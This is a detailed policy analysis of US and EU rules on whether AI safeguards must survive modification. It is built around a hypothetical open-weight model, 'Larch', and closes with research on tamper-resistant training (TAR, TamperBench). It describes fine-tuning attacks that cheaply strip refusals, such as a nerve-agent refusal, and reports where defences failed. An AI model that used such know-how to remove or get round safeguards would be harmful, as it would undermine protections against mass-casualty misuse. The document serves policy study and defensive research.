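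A new state office can make rules under the amended Act, including additional reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps require developers to publish how well their models' refusals resist fine-tuning, which would reveal weak safeguards without prohibiting them. Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). That would probably need a new statute, since the rulemaking section doesn't mention such requirements. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

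### The House bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft, like SB 53, has a $500 million revenue threshold and a published framework, and that it adds licensed auditors who would check compliance every six months. A federal centre would write AI security standards, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes as voluntary. Neither account mentions a duty concerning copies that others have modified.

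The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again counts only the modifications "the developer applies" when it defines a frontier model. It uses the term "substantial modification" for a significant change in how a model is deployed, and gives releasing the weights as an example. So if Larch's developer first offered the model through an API and later published the weights, it would have to publish a new report with its risk assessments. A hobbyist's later changes to the weights would not require another report.

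The bill gives the government more say over the content of safety plans than either state law does. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans and could presumably require them to include tests of resistance to fine-tuning. The largest companies would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their mitigations were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill penalises companies that refuse the assessment or fail to respond to it. It does not directly penalise weak mitigations, although the department's rules might make some corrections mandatory.

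The section on emergency orders explicitly covers modified models. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order its development, release or internal use suspended or restricted. Unless the order made an exception, it would also apply to any model made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning or merging it with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The secretary could also choose specific safeguards and make the restriction depend on whether they were present.

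This is the closest any of the later texts comes to SB 1047's derivative rules, but an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a hobbyist who had downloaded Larch months earlier and worked alone. The existence of the hobbyist's copy would not by itself put the developer in breach.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, summarise it as requiring certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Fines could reach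 $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies and models the law covered.

It is unclear from the press accounts whether the switch would have to work on copies outside the developer's control. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Without a similar limit, Larch's developer could hardly publish the weights.

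### Would a duty of care cover derivatives without naming them?

The Senate proposal is known only from press reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that nobody had published the text. The majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it.

Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a "duty of care" under which companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government might also gain the power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge a decision to block in federal court. Days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand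 proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

For open-weight models, such a duty would probably restore much of the responsibility that SB 1047 made explicit. Reasonable care depends on what a developer can foresee, and with thousands of altered models online, Larch's developer could not plausibly claim that it didn't expect anyone to remove a refusal. The commerce secretary could ask the developer to show how well the model's refusal to help with nerve agents withstood testers' attempts to remove it by fine-tuning.

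But the outcome would be less predictable than under a law that names derivatives. A court might decide whether the developer met a duty to *design* a safe product by looking at the model as it was when it left the developer. It might also blame the attacker, or the person who removed the refusal, instead of the developer. The signed RAISE Act had a test for such cases, while a duty of care alone would leave the matter to judges. And if no company had refusals that could resist fine-tuning, Larch's developer could argue that ordinary care did not require them. The government's best answer would be that a careful company would then have kept the weights private.

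Ordinary negligence law may already impose a similar duty. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both leave other legal duties in place, so victims of an attack could still try to sue. The Senate draft would add a regulator that could ask for evidence before anyone was hurt.

The power to block releases might matter even more. An official who thought Larch's refusal was too easy to remove could stop the company from publishing the weights without proving that the company had caused harm. That would give developers a strong reason to build durable safeguards, even if the statute never mentioned modification.

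### The federal proposals after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed before the new one meets in January will lapse unless someone reintroduces it.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns modified copies.

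The Senate talks have also weakened, since Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will no longer lead the Commerce Committee. In October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and the Democrats' majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

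Federal law could also determine whether a state may try again to require safeguards that survive modification. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, which would probably have ruled out such a requirement. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower and would block state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could perhaps still require durable safeguards but would have trouble making developers prove that they had them. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California or New York could go further.

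## What do the EU's guidelines and Code of Practice require when a model is modified?

The European Union comes closer than any American law now in force to requiring that safeguards survive modification. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to building safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. However, signing is voluntary, the commitment covers only the most advanced models, and how strong a safeguard must be depends on how dangerous the model would be without it. People who fine-tune a model almost never have duties of their own.

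The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A provider that publishes the weights of such a model still has all of these duties.

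### When does a modifier become a provider?

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test. They are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. An early version of SB 1047 set its threshold at a quarter.

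For modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as its threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The costs below assume one dollar per 10^18 operations, the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds.

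| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | $10 million |
| Trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | 6.7 × 10^25 operations | $67 million |
| Unknown size, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | $3.3 million |
| Unknown size, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 operations | $33,000 |

Suppose Larch, the imaginary model, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The rival that spent $40 million fine-tuning it would have become a developer under SB 1047, but both the rival and the pharmaceutical company that spent $12 million fall below the EU threshold. If Larch's developer kept this number secret and nobody could estimate it, both companies would become providers, so large customers have a good reason to ask for it.

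The hobbyist who spent $5,000 removing Larch's refusal to help with nerve agents used about 1/13,000 of the computing power that would have made them a provider. Ordinary fine-tuning is also far below the threshold, as it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

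Heavier kinds of training could eventually change this. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an article by the legal scholar Hacker and the operations management professor Holweg, cites an estimate that the later stages of training may have accounted for 40% of the total computing power used for OpenAI's o1. A company that did as much further training on somebody else's base model would easily pass the one-third threshold.

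Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API may not count as modifiers. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, and the original provider normally controls them when a model is offered through an API.

A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties if the original model posed no systemic risk. Its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the new training data. If the original model did pose systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties for such models.

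The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It does not discuss whether the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, but its argument suggests that the provider can be expected to.

### The Code's rule on fine-tuning attacks

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives companies specific ways to meet the Act's general duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part on systemic risk. Under its Measure 5.1, signatories must implement appropriate safeguards, including ones "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting round a model's refusals, usually with cleverly worded prompts. Signatories must also take account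 of the model's "release and distribution strategy".

Under the Code, how much tampering a safeguard must withstand depends on the company's wider assessment of risk. The Code sets no minimum number of training examples or hours of computing. A signatory must define in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, and leave a safety margin in case somebody circumvents or deactivates its safeguards. It must then test the safeguards, including against fine-tuning attacks. The testers who measure what the model can do must at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model.

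For an open-weight model, this is demanding, because the developer cannot count on filters or account checks. Suppose the testers remove Larch's refusal to help with nerve agents in an afternoon. The developer could strengthen the refusal, retrain Larch on data that omits the relevant chemistry, or keep the weights private. The Code lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard. Whether anyone can make a refusal strong enough is a separate technical question.

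The Code does not require every refusal to survive modification. If a copy of Larch without refusals would give a poisoner no meaningful help, the risk is acceptable without the safeguard, and the developer can publish a version whose refusal is easy to remove. Such a refusal might also be good enough for a closed model whose developer does not allow fine-tuning.

The rule is similar to SB 1047's combination of a safeguard duty and a release ban, but it explicitly requires companies to test for fine-tuning attacks. Its main weakness is that the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, receives the company's justification and can challenge it.

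Publishing the weights ends the duty to protect them from theft, but the duty to manage systemic risk continues. Signatories must monitor their models after release, and the Code's suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums. If what they find seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable, they must update their report to the AI Office. Larch's developer would almost certainly have to consider a popular copy that explains nerve agents.

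Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Larch's nerve-agent refusal clearly falls under the first. Its refusal to write explicit fiction does not fit any of them. Its balanced answers on abortion are hard to classify as protection against manipulation, because a one-sided answer to a user's question is very different from the strategic campaigns that the Code describes. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes or freedom of expression, so the list is more open-ended than SB 1047's.

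### What signing changes

The Act legally requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, but Measure 5.1 is not law. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only formal European technical standards can create.

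Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code of Practice. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to reduce systemic risk and explain how it does so. The Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. So a non-signatory that published Larch's weights would probably still have to explain why its safeguards were strong enough against fine-tuning, or why they did not need to be. The Commission could also give the Code general validity across the EU by approving it through a further legal act.

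The Code also allows for licence terms. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, but it must let anyone alter the model freely. A term that forbade removing refusals might therefore disqualify a small model from the Act's open-source exemptions. Larch's developer doesn't qualify for these exemptions anyway, because Larch poses systemic risk.

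### Who answers when a small fine-tune removes a safeguard?

If the hobbyist posts the altered copy of Larch online, one could argue that the hobbyist has become a provider, since the one-third threshold is only an indicator and the loss of a nerve-agent refusal may significantly change systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the threshold. The Act's definition of supplying a model also requires a commercial activity, and a hobbyist's free upload may not qualify.

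The copy's existence alone does not put Larch's developer in breach. The developer would be in breach if it had published the weights even though foreseeable fine-tuning made the risk unacceptable, or if it had ignored later evidence. If it had tested Larch properly and the hobbyist used a method that nobody anticipated, probably no one would have broken the Act's rules on models. The same is true if the original model is too small to pose systemic risk, as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B presumably is, because its provider has no duty to reduce such risk.

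Hacker and Holweg identified this kind of gap in the Commission's consultation draft, which already contained the one-third threshold. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. They argue that if only original providers have duties, nobody has to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and often will not know about it.

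This argument seems to understate the original provider's duties under the Code, at least for open-weight models, where it is easy to foresee that safeguards will be removed. The argument is stronger for smaller models and for unexpected changes. A little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways the modifier did not intend, as Hacker and Holweg point out, so computing power is a poor measure of danger.

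The proposal would keep the one-third compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of who could be harmed and how. A modifier would become a provider if it passed the threshold or if the check revealed a major risk. Changing the weights to disable refusals would typically count as a substantial modification, however little computing it took.

This would close the gap for a company that sells an altered Larch to businesses, which now has no duties as a model provider if its fine-tuning used little computing power. It would do less about anonymous hobbyists, who are unlikely to carry out a risk assessment before deliberately removing a refusal. It would also burden small firms with a judgement that is much harder than calculating computing power. Hacker and Holweg themselves argue elsewhere in the article, about models that write code, that regulating one developer is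 more efficient than regulating a thousand businesses downstream.

### Federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the work through "federated compliance", in which the original developer and the modifier each run the same tests on their own version. Larch's developer tests the original, and a hospital that fine-tunes Larch on medical records repeats the tests and looks for differences. If only the hospital's version produces instructions for making nerve agents, the hospital is responsible.

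The comparison requires access to the original, so they suggest a voluntary repository where developers could deposit unmodified models. New legislation could presume a developer at fault if it had not deposited its model, unless it proved otherwise. A second voluntary register would list modified versions. Modifiers would have lighter duties than full providers. They would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before releasing a substantial change, and a documented internal check for a minor one.

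This would work well for accidents, because the hospital would discover that its training had weakened a refusal and could fix the problem before anyone used the model. It would work less well for deliberate removal. The original Larch would pass the test because it refuses, and the altered copy would fail, so the modifier would appear solely responsible even if the refusal was very easy to remove. To reveal that weakness, the shared tests would have to include fine-tuning attacks on the original, as the Code requires.

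Liability law may fill part of the gap. EU countries have until December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want courts to treat every new provider under the AI Act as a new manufacturer too. But the Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so courts need not adopt the one-third threshold.

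The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. National negligence law covers other harms. Hacker and Holweg think it can also make original developers liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. If the original model and the modification both contributed to an injury, the victim could sue either the original developer or the modifier for the full amount.

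### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order stronger safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

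The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate information about their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, and none of the reported questions specifically concerned modified copies of models.

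After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat is much more serious for a closed model than for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The office may also struggle to check companies' claims about robustness. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Businesses that build on a model can help by complaining about its provider through a channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A software company could use this channel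 if it found that Larch's refusals disappeared after routine fine-tuning.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists no changes that affect the one-third threshold or the Code, but it does list a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The compliance deadline is 2 December 2026. The ban also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It applies to complete systems, such as an app built around a model, so it may not reach someone who publishes only weights. For an app that lets users load their own fine-tuned versions of a model, regulators will have to decide whether a safeguard that users can easily remove by fine-tuning is a reasonable measure.

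## What happened when California required one named safeguard to survive modification?

California already has a narrow law in force that requires one safeguard to survive modification. Companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that their AI systems make, and must act if they learn that a licensee has disabled the marking. The original law required them to revoke the licence. In September 2026, after a dispute about open-source software, the legislature let them send the licensee a notice instead.

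### The mark and the licence

Newsom signed Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The original text, in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

Suppose Larch can also make images. Under SB 942, each image had to carry the developer's name, Larch's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier, or a link to a permanent web page with that information. The developer also had to offer a free tool for detecting the mark. The Act does not require a mark on text, so it does not apply to Larch's answers about nerve agents or abortion.

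SB 942 dealt separately with changes to an image and changes to the model. To protect against edits to a finished image, the Act required the mark in it to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. For changes to the model, it relied on licence terms rather than engineering. Larch's marks might therefore survive any amount of cropping, while a hobbyist's altered copy of its model could still produce images with no mark.

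A developer that missed the 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence owed $5,000, and each further day counted as a new violation, so a month's delay would have cost about $150,000. A licensee that kept using the system after losing its licence faced only a court order and the other side's legal fees.

### The rule for sites that host weights

Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) in October 2025. The law postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, makers of recording devices such as cameras, and sites that host AI systems for download.

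The hosting rule applies from 1 January 2027. A site that offers a generative system's source code or weights must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required marks. The rule sets no minimum size for sites, so it could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

This rule could matter more than the licence rule when the modifier is anonymous, because a host can take down a copy of Larch without knowing who posted it. Because the rule says "knowingly", the host probably does not have to test every upload, but a complaint about a particular copy would probably give it the necessary knowledge. A cautious host might refuse any image model whose uploader did not promise that it adds marks. That would take the host little effort, but it would annoy people who share experimental models.

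### What SB 1000 changed

Becker wrote SB 1000 to update the Act. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes his statement that the law no longer accurately described the leading marking methods. Some methods could not yet withstand file compression or added noise. Becker also worried that visible labels would lead people to assume that anything unlabeled was authentic, so the bill dropped a requirement to offer them.

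SB 1000 took effect when Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Its final wording differs from the June draft, which both sides of the licensing dispute were arguing about.

| | SB 942 (2024) | SB 1000, June draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users before the Act applies | More than 1 million | No minimum | No minimum |
| Developer's duty when it licenses the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking ability | Require compliance and reserve the right to end the licence | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
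| Developer's duty if it knows a licensee broke the rules | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licence within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | End the licence or send a notice within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including modified copies | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back |
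| Must the developer monitor licensees? | Not addressed | No | No |

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's account of the enacted version, explains the new process. If Larch's developer learns at nine on a Monday morning that an advertising agency has disabled the marking, the developer has until nine on Thursday to end the agency's licence or send a notice. If it sends the notice at nine on Thursday, the agency has until nine the following Monday to restore the marks or stop using Larch, and to tell the developer which it did. If the agency does not report, or reports that it did neither, the developer must inform the attorney general.

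SB 942 would have required the developer to revoke the licence by Friday morning, even if the agency had disabled the marks by accident and could have restored them in an hour. The new process handles such accidents much better.

However, SB 1000 also extended the Act to far more people. A student who publishes a small image model in California now has the same basic duties as Google, which are to mark the output and offer a free tool for checking it. Morrison Foerster notes that the student can use someone else's tool if it qualifies. The hosting rule will presumably cover these small systems too, since it depends on the same marking requirements.

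### Did revocation contradict open-source licences?

In June 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the bill. They argued mainly that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. A programmer who builds a product on open code needs to know that nobody will withdraw permission later. A developer that has given such a licence has no right to cancel it, so it cannot comply with a law that orders cancellation.

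The companies added that revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. They preferred the approach in the EU's code on marking AI-made content, which is separate from its code on general-purpose models. According to GitHub, an open-source developer does enough under that code by telling downstream users about best practices in the documentation.

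The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, thought the companies had misdescribed the licences. In its reply, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Bradley Kühn (2026) called the companies' argument "sophistry" and urged readers to support the bill's aims.

Kühn argued that the dispute was moot because none of the widely used AI systems is free software, and most run secret code on a company's servers. Kühn's criticism that GitHub had not named a single system the law would block is fair. But Black Forest Labs has published an image model, FLUX.1 schnell, under the Apache licence, whose stated terms include an irrevocable grant of rights. Kühn could reasonably deny that a model with secret training data is free software, but the licence would still be just as hard to revoke.

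Kühn pointed out that permissive licences such as the MIT licence allow redistributors to add terms. A company could therefore publish its weights under the MIT licence with an extra clause about marking. This would work for new releases but would not affect people who already held a copy without the clause. The result would also no longer be the standard licence that programmers rely on, and it might not qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions, because the clause would limit how people could alter the model.

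The argument is harder to follow for the GPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Kühn noted that the GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaches it, but removing a mark is not in itself a breach, since the GPL lets people modify software as they like. He also pointed to a clause on conflicts with other legal obligations, under which anyone who cannot satisfy both must stop distributing the software. In the conflict he imagined, which he considered very unlikely, everyone from the original company to its licensees would have to stop. This formally resolves the contradiction, but only by ending distribution, which offers open-source developers little reassurance.

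The companies therefore seem to have been right that compulsory termination did not fit the standard licences, although a developer willing to write a special licence could have complied. Their claim that the law already covered modifiers was only partly true under SB 942, which covered only those whose own systems had more than a million users. SB 1000 made the claim broadly true by removing that threshold, which also brought hobbyists under the Act.

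The enacted version meets most of the objection. A developer that has published weights under an irrevocable licence can send a notice and never has to cancel the licence. It can probably give the general notice about legal duties in the model's documentation, much as the companies wanted. But if it knows about a breach by an identifiable licensee, it must do more, and may have to report the licensee to the attorney general.

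A licensee that ignores the notice must still stop using and sharing the system, including modified copies. An irrevocable licence is no defence, because it gives permission under copyright law and cannot excuse anyone from obeying a statute. This is more sensible than making the developer withdraw a permission it granted irrevocably.

### What the Act asks of open-weight models

If Larch's developer publishes the weights, it can include code that marks each image after the model makes it. Anyone who runs Larch on their own computer can delete that code. The Act does not clearly settle whether a developer may publish a model when users can remove the marking code.

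SB 942 required marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only as far as was technically feasible. As Morrison Foerster describes SB 1000, feasibility now limits the duty to mark content, and the requirement that marks be extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with has no separate qualification. A strict prosecutor could argue that because marking Larch's images is feasible, the marks must be very hard to remove, and that a marking step anyone can delete does not meet that requirement.

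The developer has the better argument. The requirement concerns marks in images, and deleting the marking step doesn't remove a mark from any image. The legislature also created a process for licensees who disable the marking, which would make little sense if the developer had already broken the law by making that possible. A court would probably want much clearer wording before finding that California had banned open-weight image models. But the process has been in force for barely two months, and a cautious developer might prefer not to be the test case.

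On that reading, the Act gives duties to several people rather than requiring that a model's ability to mark its output resist removal from the weights. How well those duties work depends on who removed the marks.

The advertising agency is the easy case. Larch's developer knows the agency, can contact it, and can cut it off if necessary.

Suppose instead that a hobbyist posts a copy of Larch with no marking step. The hobbyist has probably become a provider under the Act, with a possible penalty of $5,000 a day. From January, the hosting site must remove the copy once it knows the marking step is missing. Larch's developer does not have to investigate and must act only if the hobbyist is identifiable. It is unclear whether a username is enough.

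The law can hardly reach a fraudster who keeps, on a private computer, a copy of a model that no longer marks its output, because the copy is not publicly accessible, no hosting service has it, and the developer will never learn of it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists fraud among its reasons for labelling AI-made content, and describes a company that lost $25.6 million after employees joined a video call with a faked version of its finance chief. A criminal planning that kind of fraud would have good reason to use an unmarked copy.

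The marks can still help identify the far larger number of images that people make with ordinary apps and never try to disguise. But a missing mark will prove very little. Becker worried that people would trust unlabelled content, and the same could happen with hidden marks if viewers come to expect every AI-made image to have one.

### A safeguard that the legislature chose

The Act places a real burden on people who modify models. Someone who fine-tunes an image model and shares it must make sure the marks still work, provide a way to check them, and tell licensees about their duties. Unlike California's age-signal law, which has an open-source exemption, the Act makes no general exception for people who share their work freely.

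But the Act does not protect the developer's other safeguards. Suppose the developer also trained Larch to refuse to draw nudes. A life-drawing teacher may remove that refusal and publish the new version, as long as it still marks its images. The Act therefore gives no legal force to the developer's view of nudity, whereas a rule covering "safeguards" in general could give legal force to the explicit-fiction refusal.

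Marking involves value choices, and the legislature made many of them in the statute. Viewers have an interest in knowing where a picture came from, but the person who made it may want to stay anonymous. The required information identifies the system, not its user, and Morrison Foerster explains that the checking tool generally may not reveal someone's personal information without their express consent. Until 2029, the statute also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. A person who speaks through an AI-generated voice might reasonably object to a mark on every sentence.

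People outside the companies could see these choices and argue about them. The Senate passed SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, and the Assembly committee published an analysis that listed the groups asking for amendments, including Disability Rights California. GitHub and the Software Freedom Conservancy urged their readers to contact lawmakers. The revocation clause then changed, although it is unclear how much their campaigns contributed.

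Companies also had influence. Senator Becker worked with technology companies, academics, standards organisations, consumer advocates and officials helping to develop the EU's code, according to his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. This is ordinary lobbying and consultation, and voters who dislike the outcome can ask their representatives to change it.

The Act fixes what information each mark must contain but leaves the marks' specifications partly to private standards bodies. Marks must comply with widely recognised industry standards or be interoperable with them, and these bodies can revise the standards without a vote of the California legislature. Their choices could make compliance easier for a large company than for a student.

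## Can developers build safeguards that survive modification?

Developers can make it harder for a model to acquire dangerous knowledge that they left out of its training, but nobody has shown how to make a model's refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them. Leaving the knowledge out only delays an attacker, who can add it to a small model for less than $100 of computing, according to published estimates. A law that required a dangerous model's safeguards to withstand any modification would in practice stop its developer from publishing the weights.

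### Rehearsing attacks before release

The best-known attempt to make safeguards last is a training method called tampering attack resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released it in 2024. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. With TAR, the developer rehearses attacks on its own model:

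1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, for example one that scrambles how the model processes text related to biological weapons.
2. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.
3. It measures how badly the safeguard now works in the copy, and how far the original has lost ordinary abilities.
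4. It adjusts the original's weights to reduce both problems, discards the copy and returns to step 2.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran this loop 750 times. For biology, they minimised 4 × (failure of the safeguard after the simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary abilities). Raising the 4 makes the safeguard more resistant but the model less useful.

Training the safeguard also requires a measure of the attacker's failure. Earlier researchers tried to maximise the attacker's error, meaning how badly the model predicts hazardous text during the attack. This blocked only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. TAR instead aims for maximum entropy, where the attacked copy treats every possible next word as about equally likely. With this target, the safeguard eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

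Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Meta's Llama 3 8B against up to 26 attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, on which random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Ordinary model | Best earlier safeguard, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
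| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

These results were much better than any reported before, but the loss of general knowledge was large. Despite the good averages, TAR failed against four of the 26 biology attacks, which brought the score back to 60% or more. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

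### What later tests found

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found that TAR's protection at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the attacker's training examples appeared. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a software library that overrode their random settings, so their test attacks reused example orders from TAR's own training. After correcting this, they found consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable resistance beyond that. A developer could have given the original results to a regulator in good faith, and both would have overestimated the safeguard.

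In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of whether refusals survive modification. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74.

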